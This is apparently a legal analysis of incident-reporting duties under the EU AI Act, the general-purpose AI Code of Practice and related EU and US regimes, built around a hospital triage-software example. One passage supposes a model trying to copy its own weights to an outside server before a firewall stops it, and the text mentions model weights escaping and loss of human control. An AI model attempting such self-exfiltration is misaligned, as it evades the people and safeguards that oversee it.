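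The words "placed on the Union market" also leave it unclear whether a hospital must report incidents involving a ranking tool it built for its own wards. The hospital has put the tool into service but has not placed it on any market. Article 73(9) suggests that the hospital must report. It narrows the reporting duty for certain systems "placed on the market or put into service", and there would be no need to mention systems put into service if the duty never covered them.

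### When the report goes to the AI Office

The July 2026 amendments gave the AI Office exclusive power to supervise certain AI systems, and their providers must report serious incidents to it instead of to a national authority. Article 75(1) covers two groups of systems:

- systems built on a general-purpose model, where the same provider, or another provider in the same undertaking (roughly, the same corporate group), developed both the model and the system;
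- systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine, which under EU law has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Under the exceptions to the rule for a shared provider, national authorities keep control of AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice. They also keep control of certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. These exceptions do not apply to the rule for very large platforms.

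The Indian company reports to Germany as long as it is independent of the Californian company. If the Californian company buys it, the model and the software come from the same undertaking, so reports go to the AI Office instead. The software itself doesn't change, and the hospital may not know about the sale. Reports could also go to the AI Office if the Indian company trained the model so extensively that it became the provider of a modified model.

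Under Article 75(1a), the AI Office must promptly send the relevant information to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the provider or its legal representative is situated. That may not be where the harm occurred. Suppose the Californian company builds the ranking software itself and has a representative in Ireland. The company reports the death in Germany to the AI Office, which informs the Irish authority. Article 75(1a) does not require the AI Office to inform Germany.

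The German authority may still hear of the death from the hospital. According to the European Parliament and Council, national authorities still supervise deployers outside the provider's corporate group, so the hospital should inform the German authority under Article 26(5). That authority could not take enforcement action against the Californian company, but it could ask the AI Office to look into the matter. The AI Office would have up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. It would have to notify the German authority before restricting the software in Germany or withdrawing it from the market there.

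The provider's time limits, the ban on altering evidence and the seven days for appropriate measures also apply in these cases. However, Article 75(1a) replaces the location rule with a duty to report "any serious incidents" to the AI Office. Read literally, this duty would cover a death in Brazil, because the incident need not have happened in a member state. Legislators probably did not mean to create a worldwide duty for these providers alone.

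| Case | Where the provider reports |
|---|---|
| Indian software on an unrelated company's model; death in Germany | German authority |
| The same software; deaths in Germany, France and Italy | Authorities of all three countries |
| The same software; death in Brazil | No addressee under Article 73 |
| Software never marketed in the EU; output used in Germany | No duty on a literal reading |
| Californian company's own software on its own model; death in Germany | AI Office, which informs the authority in the representative's country |
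| Recruitment tool that is part of a very large online platform | AI Office |
| Power company's control system, from the developer of its model | National authority |

In the last case, other EU law on infrastructure may narrow what the provider has to report under the AI Act.

### When the duty begins

The July 2026 amendments postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain most of the rules for high-risk systems. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including sorting emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which the amendments did not postpone.

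The simplest reading is therefore that Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that the amendments kept that general start date, except for provisions with their own dates. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, an annotated edition of the article, still gives 2 August 2026 as the start date. There is also a practical argument for an early start, because a company can report a death without waiting for technical standards.

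But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and nearly all of Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, has been postponed. Supporters of the 2026 date could reply that Article 73 can rely on the classification in Article 6 before that article takes effect.

Article 111(2) is harder to overcome. Under it, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before "the date of application of Chapter III" only if the design changes significantly from that date on. If the German patient dies in March 2027, the software must have been in service before December 2027, and its design cannot yet have changed after that date. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, including Article 73, would therefore not bind the Indian company. The same would be true of every incident with an Annex III system before December 2027.

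The phrase "the date of application of Chapter III" is imprecise because parts of the chapter apply from different dates. However, the European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals that the grace period is meant to give providers of high-risk systems enough time. They also say that one reason for the postponement was the late appointment of national authorities, which would have to receive most of the reports. December 2027 is therefore the better answer for Annex III systems, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, although the amended Act does not state either date for Article 73.

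The deployer's duty is clearly postponed, because Article 26 is in one of the postponed sections. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for Article 27, which is in the same section and requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights. If Article 73 had applied since August 2026, providers would have had to report incidents for 16 months before hospitals had any duty under the Act to tell them about one.

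The amendments removed AI in machinery from the scope of Article 73. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law by 2 August 2028, including ones that reflect Article 73.

### Older systems after 2027

Article 111(2) exempts systems placed on the market before December 2027 for as long as their design stays the same, so it will still matter long after that date. Under the recitals, a company that lawfully placed one unit on the market before then can keep selling units of the same type and model without extra obligations.

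Suppose the Indian company sells its first copy to a German hospital in November 2027 and sells the unchanged software to fifty more hospitals over the next five years. If a patient dies in one of these hospitals in 2032, the company might have no duty to report the death under Article 73. The hospital might have no duty to inform the company either, because the exemption covers all "operators", a term that includes deployers. A competitor that launched similar software in January 2028 would have to report the same kind of death.

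The exemption ends when the design changes significantly. A recital in the original Act treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which can also make a hospital a provider if it modifies a system. AI products change often, so many will probably lose the exemption within a few years. Replacing the underlying model with a newer one might be enough, but this is unsettled. The rule also gives providers a reason to launch before the deadline and then put off major redesigns, including ones that would make the product safer.

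Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 111(2) does not specify whether a public hospital counts as a public authority. AI components of certain large EU databases have their own rule in Article 111 and must comply by the end of 2030.

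### The Commission's guidance is still a draft

Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published it yet.

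The draft is unfinished. Several of its lists end in an ellipsis, including the list of situations in which a deployer cannot reach the provider. A line on when providers need to communicate with the bodies that certify products breaks off before listing any cases. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, reported broad industry criticism of the undefined and vague terms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. Clarifying those terms is one of the draft's main aims.

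The July 2026 amendments have also made parts of the draft out of date. It still treats machinery as subject to Article 73 and does not mention reports to the AI Office under Article 75(1a), which did not exist when the Commission wrote the draft. The template has the same limitation, since the Commission designed it for reports to market surveillance authorities, but it can still help a company decide what information to collect. The 24-hour periods and the fallback for unknown locations come from the draft, not the Act, so both are provisional.

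### Fines for failing to report

The penalty for failing to report depends on who supervises the system. If a national authority supervises it, national law sets the penalty. The amended Article 99 allows member states to use warnings and other non-monetary measures as well as fines, so the same failure could lead to a large fine in one country and a warning in another.

An authority may still be able to impose the Act's own fines, of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, indirectly. Article 73 is not among the provisions that carry these fines, but the requirement for providers to have a quality management system is, and that system must include procedures for reporting serious incidents. This would help more against a company that had no reporting procedure than against one that had a good procedure and ignored it.

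The AI Office has a clearer power under Article 75c(4), which lets it impose fines at the €15 million or 3% level for breaches of any applicable provision of the Act, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". If the Californian company failed to report a death caused by its own ranking software, the AI Office could fine the company, order it to comply, and impose daily penalty payments until it did.

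For large companies, the maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, and for the somewhat larger "small mid-caps" that the amendments added, the maximum is the lower amount. A start-up with a turnover of €5 million could be fined up to €150,000.

The list includes deployers' duties under Article 26, so the German hospital could be fined at the €15 million or 3% level if it failed to tell the Indian company about the death. If the company itself failed to report, the penalty would be whatever German law provides.

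## Reports on general-purpose models

The duty to report incidents with high-risk systems will probably not apply before December 2027, but a separate duty for the most powerful general-purpose models is already in force. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, it took effect on 2 August 2025, and the July 2026 amendments did not change it. Under Article 55(1)(c), the provider of a systemic-risk model must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The provider reports to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities.

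In the hospital case, this duty falls on the Californian company. If it released its model in 2026 and the patient died in March 2027, the Indian company and the hospital would probably have no duty to report under the AI Act yet. The Californian company, though furthest from the ward, would then be the only company that had to report the death.

### What Article 55 leaves open

Article 55 sets no deadline in days. It leaves open whether "undue delay" is measured from the death, from the day the developer hears of it, or from the day the developer learns that its model played a part. It does not specify when a report to a national authority is appropriate or which authority should receive it. The European Commission (2025) expressly left the Article 55 duty out of its draft guidance on Article 73, so a developer cannot assume that the draft's but-for test or 24-hour periods apply.

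The definition of a serious incident also creates a difficulty, because Article 3(49) refers to an incident or malfunction of an AI system, while Article 55 concerns models. A model can harm a patient only through a system that someone has built on it. If the Californian model summarises the patient's symptoms correctly but the Indian company's own code then sorts her into the wrong category, the system has malfunctioned even though the model worked correctly.

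Under *Recital 115* in the Act's preamble (ai-act-law.eu), a provider should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident", so the duty depends on the model's own part in the harm. However, "causes" is arguably narrower than "directly or indirectly" in Article 3(49), and recitals are not binding. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty covers incidents during a developer's internal testing.

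A single death probably counts as a serious incident under Article 55(1)(c), as long as the model itself is in the systemic-risk class. A developer might object that a single wrong ranking has nothing to do with systemic risk, which the Act defines as a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and can spread at scale, but the article refers simply to "serious incidents".

Article 55 has no geographical limit either. If the patient died in Brazil, Article 73 would name no authority to receive the Indian company's report. The Californian company could still report to the AI Office, and on a literal reading it would have to. Another part of Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks "at Union level", which could support a narrower reading. However, the same fault in the model could also kill a patient in Germany.

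### Deadlines under the Code of Practice

Developers can use the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show that they comply with these duties. The code sets fixed deadlines for companies that sign its safety and security chapter.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
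| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to mental or physical health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model contributed is enough. The Code allows exceptions "in exceptional circumstances", which it does not define.

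The limits of 2, 10 and 15 days match those in Article 73, but they run from the day the signatory learns of its model's involvement. Suppose the hospital recognises the wrong ranking on 1 March and tells the Indian company on 9 March, but the Californian company hears nothing until 1 June. The Californian company's first report is due by 11 June, more than three months after the hospital recognised the error.

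The Code's five-day limit for reporting security breaches has no counterpart in Article 73. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody has yet been harmed, the theft probably fits none of the four classes of harm in Article 3(49). The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own, so a signatory could argue that the theft is not yet a serious incident. But signatories should probably report it, because a separate deadline for security breaches would have little purpose if a breach counted only after it had caused some other listed harm.

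The Code is also stricter on fundamental rights than the Commission's draft reading of Article 73, which counts only large-scale interference. If a recruitment tool rejects one applicant because of her ethnicity, the tool's provider might not have to report it, while the developer of the underlying model might have to report it to the AI Office within 15 days. Signatories can cover similar incidents in one report if they occur within the same reporting period, and can give less detail about less severe incidents.

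After the first report, a signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If the Californian company files its first report on 11 June, its updates are due by 9 July and 6 August. If it resolves the incident on 20 August, the final report is due by 19 October.

An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The signatory's own measures therefore determine when the monthly reports stop, and the Code sets no overall time limit. This gives the signatory some reason to close the case early. It must keep its records for at least five years from the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later.

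### What the report contains

The Commission published a template for model reports in early November 2025. It said the template would promote consistent reporting and help companies keep their commitments under the Code, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). This template is separate from the draft template for high-risk systems. It follows the Code's list of nine items of information, the first seven of which belong in the first report. The right-hand column below shows what the Californian company might write about the German death.

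| Item | Due in first report? | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Yes | The day of the wrong ranking; no end date if the fault persists |
| Harm and victim | Yes | One death, without personal data that EU law protects |
| Chain of events | Yes | Wrong output, low ranking, long wait, death |
| Model involved | Yes | The version in use that day |
| Material on the model's involvement | Yes | Server logs, if the company kept them |
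| Company's response | Yes | Return to an earlier version of the model |
| Recommendations to authorities | Yes | Warn other hospitals that use the software |
| Root cause analysis | No | The inputs and outputs, and why any safeguards failed |
| Related patterns from monitoring | No | Similar errors or near misses at other customers |

The company has to report only to the best of its knowledge and must record what is missing, so it could meet the deadline with a report that contains little detail. The Californian company cannot describe the wait or the death unless the Indian company or the hospital tells it about them. If the hospital had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, the developer would have no logs of the patient's case.

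Samwald and colleagues recognise that relevant information may be scattered, overwritten or lost by the time a company becomes aware of an incident. Signatories therefore agree to keep track of it before an incident occurs. But the Code does not specify how long ordinary server logs must be kept, and in the example above, a company that deletes them after 30 days would no longer have them.

The law firm act legal points out that the template has no field for whether a report is the first, an update or the final one. An official who opened the third report on the German death might mistake it for a new incident, although the company could easily prevent this by stating the report's status in the text.

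A larger weakness is that the company that trained the model writes the analysis of what went wrong. It has a commercial interest in blaming the Indian company's software or the hospital's staff, and in many cases it will be the only party with enough access to the model to find the cause. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* criticises the EU rules for not requiring an independent external investigation.

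### Reports from customers and users

Signatories agree to look for incidents by reviewing police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also consider other methods, such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find faults, and logs that protect users' privacy.

The Code also requires signatories to make it easier for companies that modify or build on the model, users and other third parties to report incidents. These third parties can report to the developer or directly to the AI Office and national authorities. The Indian company or a nurse in the German hospital could write to the AI Office, but the company would still have to file its own report under Article 73 once that duty begins.

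The wording is weak, though, because signatories have to tell these people about direct reporting channels only "if available". The Code lists reporting forms and anonymous channels only as examples of good monitoring. A developer that offered only a general customer service address could argue that it had kept its commitment.

### Near misses

The Code does not require signatories to report near misses as incidents, but they must consider whether a near miss undermines their case for the model's safety.

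Before releasing a systemic-risk model, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report, which explains among other things why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" that explanation. The Code gives near misses as an example of such grounds, including near misses with a competitor's similar model. A near miss requires an update only if it meets this general test, which the signatory applies itself.

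Suppose a nurse notices that the ranking software keeps putting unconscious patients at the bottom of the list, and corrects the order before anyone is harmed. The Californian company learns of this from a complaint. The Code singles out four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A ranking error has little to do with any of them, so the company could reasonably leave its Model Report unchanged. That choice would be harder to defend if the model had tried to copy its own weights to an outside server and a firewall had stopped it.

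Even in the firewall case, the AI Office could take a while to learn of the near miss. The company has "a reasonable amount of time" to complete the update and then five business days to share it. The update must include a changelog explaining why the document changed, so the near miss might appear there as one of several reasons. Providers must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions, but the Code does not require those updates to list near misses.

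Near misses can also lead a signatory to reassess its Framework, the document that describes how it manages systemic risk in general. The AI Office receives the Framework and any updates, but if the signatory concludes that no update is necessary, the Code does not require it to send its reasoning.

A serious incident report should include any patterns connected to the incident, such as data on earlier near misses. The AI Office might therefore learn about the unconscious patients only after one of them had died.

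Schwab and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Gomez and colleagues, which found that both the EU and Californian rules have a gap because they don't require near misses to be reported. It also found no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. If a fault made patients wait an extra hour but seriously harmed none of them, it would not have to be reported, even if it affected hundreds.

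### Who has signed, and what binds the others

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A further company, xAI, has signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the reporting rules. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The reporting rules matter to fewer companies than have signed the Code, because the safety chapter is relevant only to the few with systemic-risk models.

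A developer that has not signed the Code still has to report, since Article 55(1)(c) binds every provider of a systemic-risk model. Unless it follows a harmonised European standard, Article 55(2) requires it to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. If it took 20 days to report a death, it would have to persuade the Commission that the delay was not "undue". The Commission has endorsed the Code as an adequate way to comply, so it would probably judge the delay against the Code's ten-day limit.

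The Code is not law, even for its signatories. A signatory that reported a death on the twelfth day would have missed the Code's deadline, but it could still argue that it had met the Act's looser standard. It is also possible to follow the Code and still breach the Act, because under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

### When one event needs two reports

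From December 2027, the German patient's death could require two reports, one from the Indian company to the German authority and, if the model contributed, one from the Californian company to the AI Office. Neither company's report would fulfil the other's duty. The Californian company might also have to inform the German authority "as appropriate", which seems sensible when that authority is already investigating the death.

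The table assumes that both duties apply and that the model carries systemic risk, except where stated.

| Event | Who files the system report | Who files the model report |
|---|---|---|
| The Californian model's wrong output leads to the German patient's death | Indian company | Californian company |
| The model's output is correct, but the Indian company's own code misplaces the patient | Indian company | Probably nobody |
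| The model is wrong but does not carry systemic risk | Indian company | Nobody |
| The Californian company sells its own ranking software, and its model's error leads to the death | Californian company | Californian company |
| The Californian company has clearly excluded the EU, but the Indian company sells there anyway | Indian company | Indian company |
| A general chatbot outside the high-risk categories contributes to a user's death | Nobody | The model's developer |
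| Thieves copy the model's weights, and nobody has yet come to harm | Nobody | The model's developer, if it follows the Code |

When the Californian company provides both the model and the software, both reports go to the AI Office. The European Parliament and Council created the rule for such system reports in July 2026, but did not specify whether one document can fulfil both duties. After a death, both deadlines would be ten days, but they could start on different dates if the company learned of the death before it suspected the model. Until the AI Office clarifies this, filing two reports that refer to each other would be safest.

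### Fines

Article 101 of the Act allows the Commission, which includes the AI Office, to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fine applies only to intentional or negligent breaches, so a developer that never heard of a death could defend itself by showing that it had monitored its model properly.

The lower cap on fines that small companies get under the rules for systems does not apply to the rules for models. A start-up with a turnover of €5 million could in theory be fined €15 million for failing to report an incident with its model, although any fine must be proportionate.

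The Commission could impose these fines only from 2 August 2026, a year after the duty to report began. Its other enforcement powers, such as demanding information or access to a model, also began that day, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance. If the Californian company released its model in June 2025, it might face no penalty for not reporting a death in March 2027.

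The Commission has started by requesting information. In November 2026, Uuk reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Three civil society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, have urged EU leaders to ensure that evaluations, removal from the market and fines can follow. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check what developers tell it, because the most demanding duties for these models depend on the companies' own declarations.

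## Sectoral and cybersecurity regimes that also demand a report

EU laws other than the AI Act could also require a report of the German patient's death. These laws require reports about medical devices, personal data, essential services, finance and the security of digital products. They matter especially before December 2027, when the AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems probably begins.

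### Medical devices

The ranking software may well be a medical device, because EU law treats software as one if its manufacturer intends it for purposes such as diagnosis, prognosis or treatment. The main device law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation. It requires the manufacturer to report. The manufacturer is normally the company that markets the device under its own name, which here is the Indian company.

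According to Advisera's *Article 87*, manufacturers must report any serious incident with a device available in the EU. The European Commission's draft guidance on the AI Act quotes the definition of an incident, which includes malfunctions, declines in performance, use errors caused by a product's ergonomics, and inadequate information from the manufacturer. An incident is serious if it led, or might have led, to a death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. Near misses can therefore count, unlike under the AI Act. If a nurse catches a wrong ranking that could have killed a patient, the Indian company may still have to report it.

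The manufacturer must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within 10 days if it involves a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health, and 2 days if there is a serious threat to public health. The AI Act has similar limits, but device manufacturers can't wait as long for proof. Outside its special rule for deaths, the AI Act requires a report once a causal link is reasonably likely, while device law requires one once a link is "reasonably possible". A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must still report it.

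Article 88 adds a duty to report statistically significant increases in non-serious incidents if they could change the balance between a device's benefits and risks. This could cover a fault that the AI Act would not, such as one that makes hundreds of patients wait an extra hour but seriously harms none of them.

The regulation does not require hospitals to report, but member states must encourage reports from health professionals and patients. National law can go further. A German ordinance, for example, requires professional users of devices to report suspected serious incidents to the federal device authority without delay.

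A manufacturer outside the EU has the same duty as one inside it. It must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, who has to pass on complaints and reports of suspected incidents immediately. The manufacturer sends its report to the authority of the member state where the incident occurred. Manufacturers must also report safety measures they take abroad if the same device is on sale in the EU and the reason for the measure is not limited to the foreign market. If the Indian company withdrew its software in Brazil because of a fault that was also in German hospitals' copies, it would have to tell European authorities.

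### Data breaches, essential services and banks

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The hospital is probably the controller of its patients' records, and the Indian company is its processor. A breach of security triggers the reporting duty if it leads to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access.

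The controller must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. A processor must notify the controller without undue delay, but need not notify the authority. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, the controller counts as aware once its processor has informed it. A slow processor in India can therefore delay the report without causing the hospital to miss its deadline, although the processor would be breaking the law.

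A foreign company can also be the controller, for example if the Californian company offers a health chatbot directly to people in Germany. If it has no establishment in the EU, it cannot report to a single lead authority. The same guidelines require it to notify the authority of every member state where affected people live, even if it has a representative in one of those states. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the notification deadline to 96 hours, restricting the duty to high-risk breaches, and creating a single entry point for reports under several EU laws.

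NIS2, a 2022 directive on cybersecurity, covers "essential" and "important" entities in sectors such as energy, transport and health, including many hospitals. These entities must report any significant incident, meaning an event that compromises data, or services that depend on the entity's IT systems, and that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. The entity must send the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or another competent authority an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.

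The Indian company would normally have no duty under NIS2, because it only supplies an essential entity. But NIS2 directly covers cloud providers and some other digital businesses. If such a business is based outside the EU but offers services there, it must appoint a representative in a member state it serves, and that state then has jurisdiction. If it appoints nobody, any member state where it offers services can take action against it.

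For banks, insurers and other financial entities, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) replaces the reporting rules in NIS2. They must report a major incident that compromises the security of their IT systems and seriously affects systems behind their critical or important functions. They must notify their financial supervisor within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due 72 hours after the first notification, and a final report a month after the intermediate one.

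The bank must report even if its technology supplier is at fault. It may hire another company to file the report, but it remains responsible. Suppose a German bank's credit scoring runs on the Indian company's servers, and the servers fail. The bank then has hours to report an outage that only the Indian company may be able to explain. DORA requires the bank's contract to oblige the supplier to help, but does not require the supplier to report to the bank's supervisor.

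European supervisors oversee technology suppliers that they designate as critical to the financial sector. A bank may use a critical supplier from outside the EU only if the supplier sets up a subsidiary in the EU within 12 months of being designated.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which include software and connected devices. Most of its rules apply from December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, an online guide to these duties, lists two triggers, neither of which requires harm to a person: an actively exploited vulnerability and a severe incident that affects the product's security.

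The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of either event and a full notification within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For an incident, it is due within a month of the full notification.

The manufacturer files only once, through an online platform that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is responsible for. The report goes to the CSIRT of the member state where the manufacturer has its main establishment and, except in particularly exceptional circumstances, to ENISA at the same time. That CSIRT must pass it on without delay to the CSIRTs of the other member states where the product is available, though it may hold a report back for justified security reasons. Article 73 of the AI Act, by contrast, requires a company whose software harms people in three countries to file three reports.

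The main establishment is where the manufacturer takes most of its decisions about its products' cybersecurity. Article 14, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, also covers manufacturers with no main establishment in the EU. It provides a series of fallbacks, which Sorena, a compliance vendor, lists in the same order. The manufacturer reports in the first of these member states that it can identify:

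1. the one where its authorised representative for the largest number of its products is based;
2. the one where the importer of the largest number of its products is based;
3. the one where the distributor of the largest number of its products is based;
4. the one with the most users of its products.

Suppose the Indian company has no office in the EU and sells through an importer in the Netherlands. The AI Act requires it to appoint a representative before selling a high-risk system, but the Cyber Resilience Act makes this optional. Without a representative, it reports to the Dutch CSIRT, even if the only hospital under attack is in Germany. If it sells directly and most of its users are in Germany, it reports to the German CSIRT. The manufacturer applies the order using the information it has, so it need not trace every user before filing.

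Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) explains that the reporting duty applies no matter when the manufacturer placed the product on the market, even after support has ended. A company does not have to search its old products for problems, but it must report those it learns of. Software that a company sells in November 2027 and never redesigns could therefore fall outside Article 73 of the AI Act but still be subject to this duty.

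The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices and generally does not cover software that customers use only as an online service. If the Indian company's installed software calls a model on the Californian company's servers, that model is probably not part of the product under the Act, because the Indian company did not develop it or have it developed. The Indian company might still have to report an attack on the Californian servers if the attack compromised the ranking software.

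### Two US regimes that reach foreign products

If the Indian company also sells its software to a hospital in Texas, and the software is a medical device under US law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires reports under Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 803, whose current form comes largely from a 2014 rule, sets separate duties for manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" such as hospitals.

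A manufacturer, foreign or American, has 30 calendar days to report once it has information that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again. The limit falls to five work days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has asked for faster reports.

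An importer has 30 calendar days to report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA and the manufacturer, and must also tell the manufacturer about malfunctions. If the Texan hospital downloads the software directly from India, there may be no importer. A hospital has ten work days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer. It reports a serious injury to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it does not know who the manufacturer is. It also sends the FDA a yearly summary.

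These duties make it harder for a foreign manufacturer to remain unaware of a death, and the FDA learns of the death even if the manufacturer doesn't report it. In its guidance, the FDA also expects manufacturers to report events that occur abroad if they sell the same or a similar device in the United States. The German patient's death could therefore require a report to the FDA.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires reports of crashes that involve automated driving. Its order covers systems that do the driving themselves and "Level 2" systems, which can steer and control speed while a human driver stays fully engaged. NHTSA first issued the order in 2021. The current version, the third amendment, took effect on 16 June 2025.

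NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* requires reports from manufacturers of vehicles and equipment, including developers of driving systems, and from companies that operate self-driving vehicles. Individual owners and drivers do not have to report. A crash is reportable only if the system was in use during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. A report is due within five days of notice if someone died or went to hospital, if the vehicle struck a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian, or if an airbag deployed. For self-driving vehicles, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing after the crash. Certain less serious crashes of self-driving vehicles go into a monthly report.

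The previous version gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA extended this to five days because companies had to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays, while its own follow-up often began several days later. It also stopped requiring most duplicate reports, which it had found added little and sometimes caused confusion. If a foreign software developer, a carmaker and a fleet operator are all responsible for the same car, one report is enough unless another of them has materially different information. Each must still make sure that someone has reported the crash.

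### Who reports, and how quickly

The table gives the deadline for each report. Unless otherwise noted, each deadline runs from when the reporting organisation becomes aware of the event.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer | Device authority where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death or unanticipated serious deterioration in health; 2 for a serious public health threat | Final report after the investigation |
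| GDPR | Controller | Data protection authority | 72 hours, where feasible | Missing information without undue further delay |
| NIS2 | Essential or important entity | CSIRT or competent authority | 24 hours | 72 hours; final report one month after that notification |
| DORA | Financial entity | Financial supervisor | 4 hours after classification as major, normally within 24 hours of awareness | 72 hours after the first report; final report one month after the intermediate one |
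| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer | CSIRT and ENISA | 24 hours | 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix is available, or one month after the notification of an incident |
| FDA rules | Manufacturer | FDA | 30 calendar days; 5 work days in urgent cases | 30 calendar days after new information |
| FDA rules | Importer | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days | New information on the same terms |
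| FDA rules | Hospital | Manufacturer, and the FDA for deaths | 10 work days | Yearly summary |
| NHTSA order | Manufacturer or operator | NHTSA | 5 days, or the 15th of the next month for less serious crashes | Within a month of certain new information |

The product laws require the manufacturer to report, which can usually find the fault and repair every copy. But when the manufacturer is abroad, authorities may struggle to enforce the duty, and the company may hear of the harm late. NIS2 and DORA place the duty on the organisation that runs the service. A German authority can easily reach a German bank or hospital, which will notice an outage quickly but may depend on a foreign supplier to explain the cause. The GDPR also places the duty on the organisation closest to the people affected, but it requires the processor to tell that organisation what it knows.

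### When the AI Act gives way to other laws

When a high-risk AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73(10) of the AI Act limits the provider's reporting duty to breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. If the ranking software is a device and systematically ranked patients of one ethnic group too low, the Indian company would have to report this under the AI Act to the authority Germany had chosen for the purpose.

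This exception does not limit other companies' duties. On a literal reading of Article 26(5), the hospital would still have to tell the market surveillance authority about the death once that article applies. If a systemic-risk model caused the death, the Californian company would still have to report it to the AI Office under Article 55.

The European Parliament wanted to integrate the AI requirements fully into product laws such as those for devices. According to MedTech Europe, an industry association, the Council's preference for parallel requirements prevailed in the July 2026 amendments. A revision of device law is still under way, and the Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027 (Council of the European Union, 2026).

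Article 73(9) makes a similar exception for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. In the Future of Life Institute's online edition, it applies to providers that are subject to EU laws with "equivalent" reporting obligations. The Act does not define "equivalent", but the Commission's draft guidance includes NIS2, DORA and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The last of these requires operators of critical services to report significant disruptions within 24 hours.

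The draft does not fit the wording of Article 73(9) well. The exception depends on the provider's own duties, but these three laws mostly bind the organisation that uses the AI system. Suppose the Indian company sells control software to a German electricity network. The network operator is subject to NIS2 but the Indian company is not, so the wording of Article 73(9) suggests that the company must report an irreversible blackout under the AI Act. The draft instead appears to exempt all AI systems in the electricity sector because other laws cover that sector.

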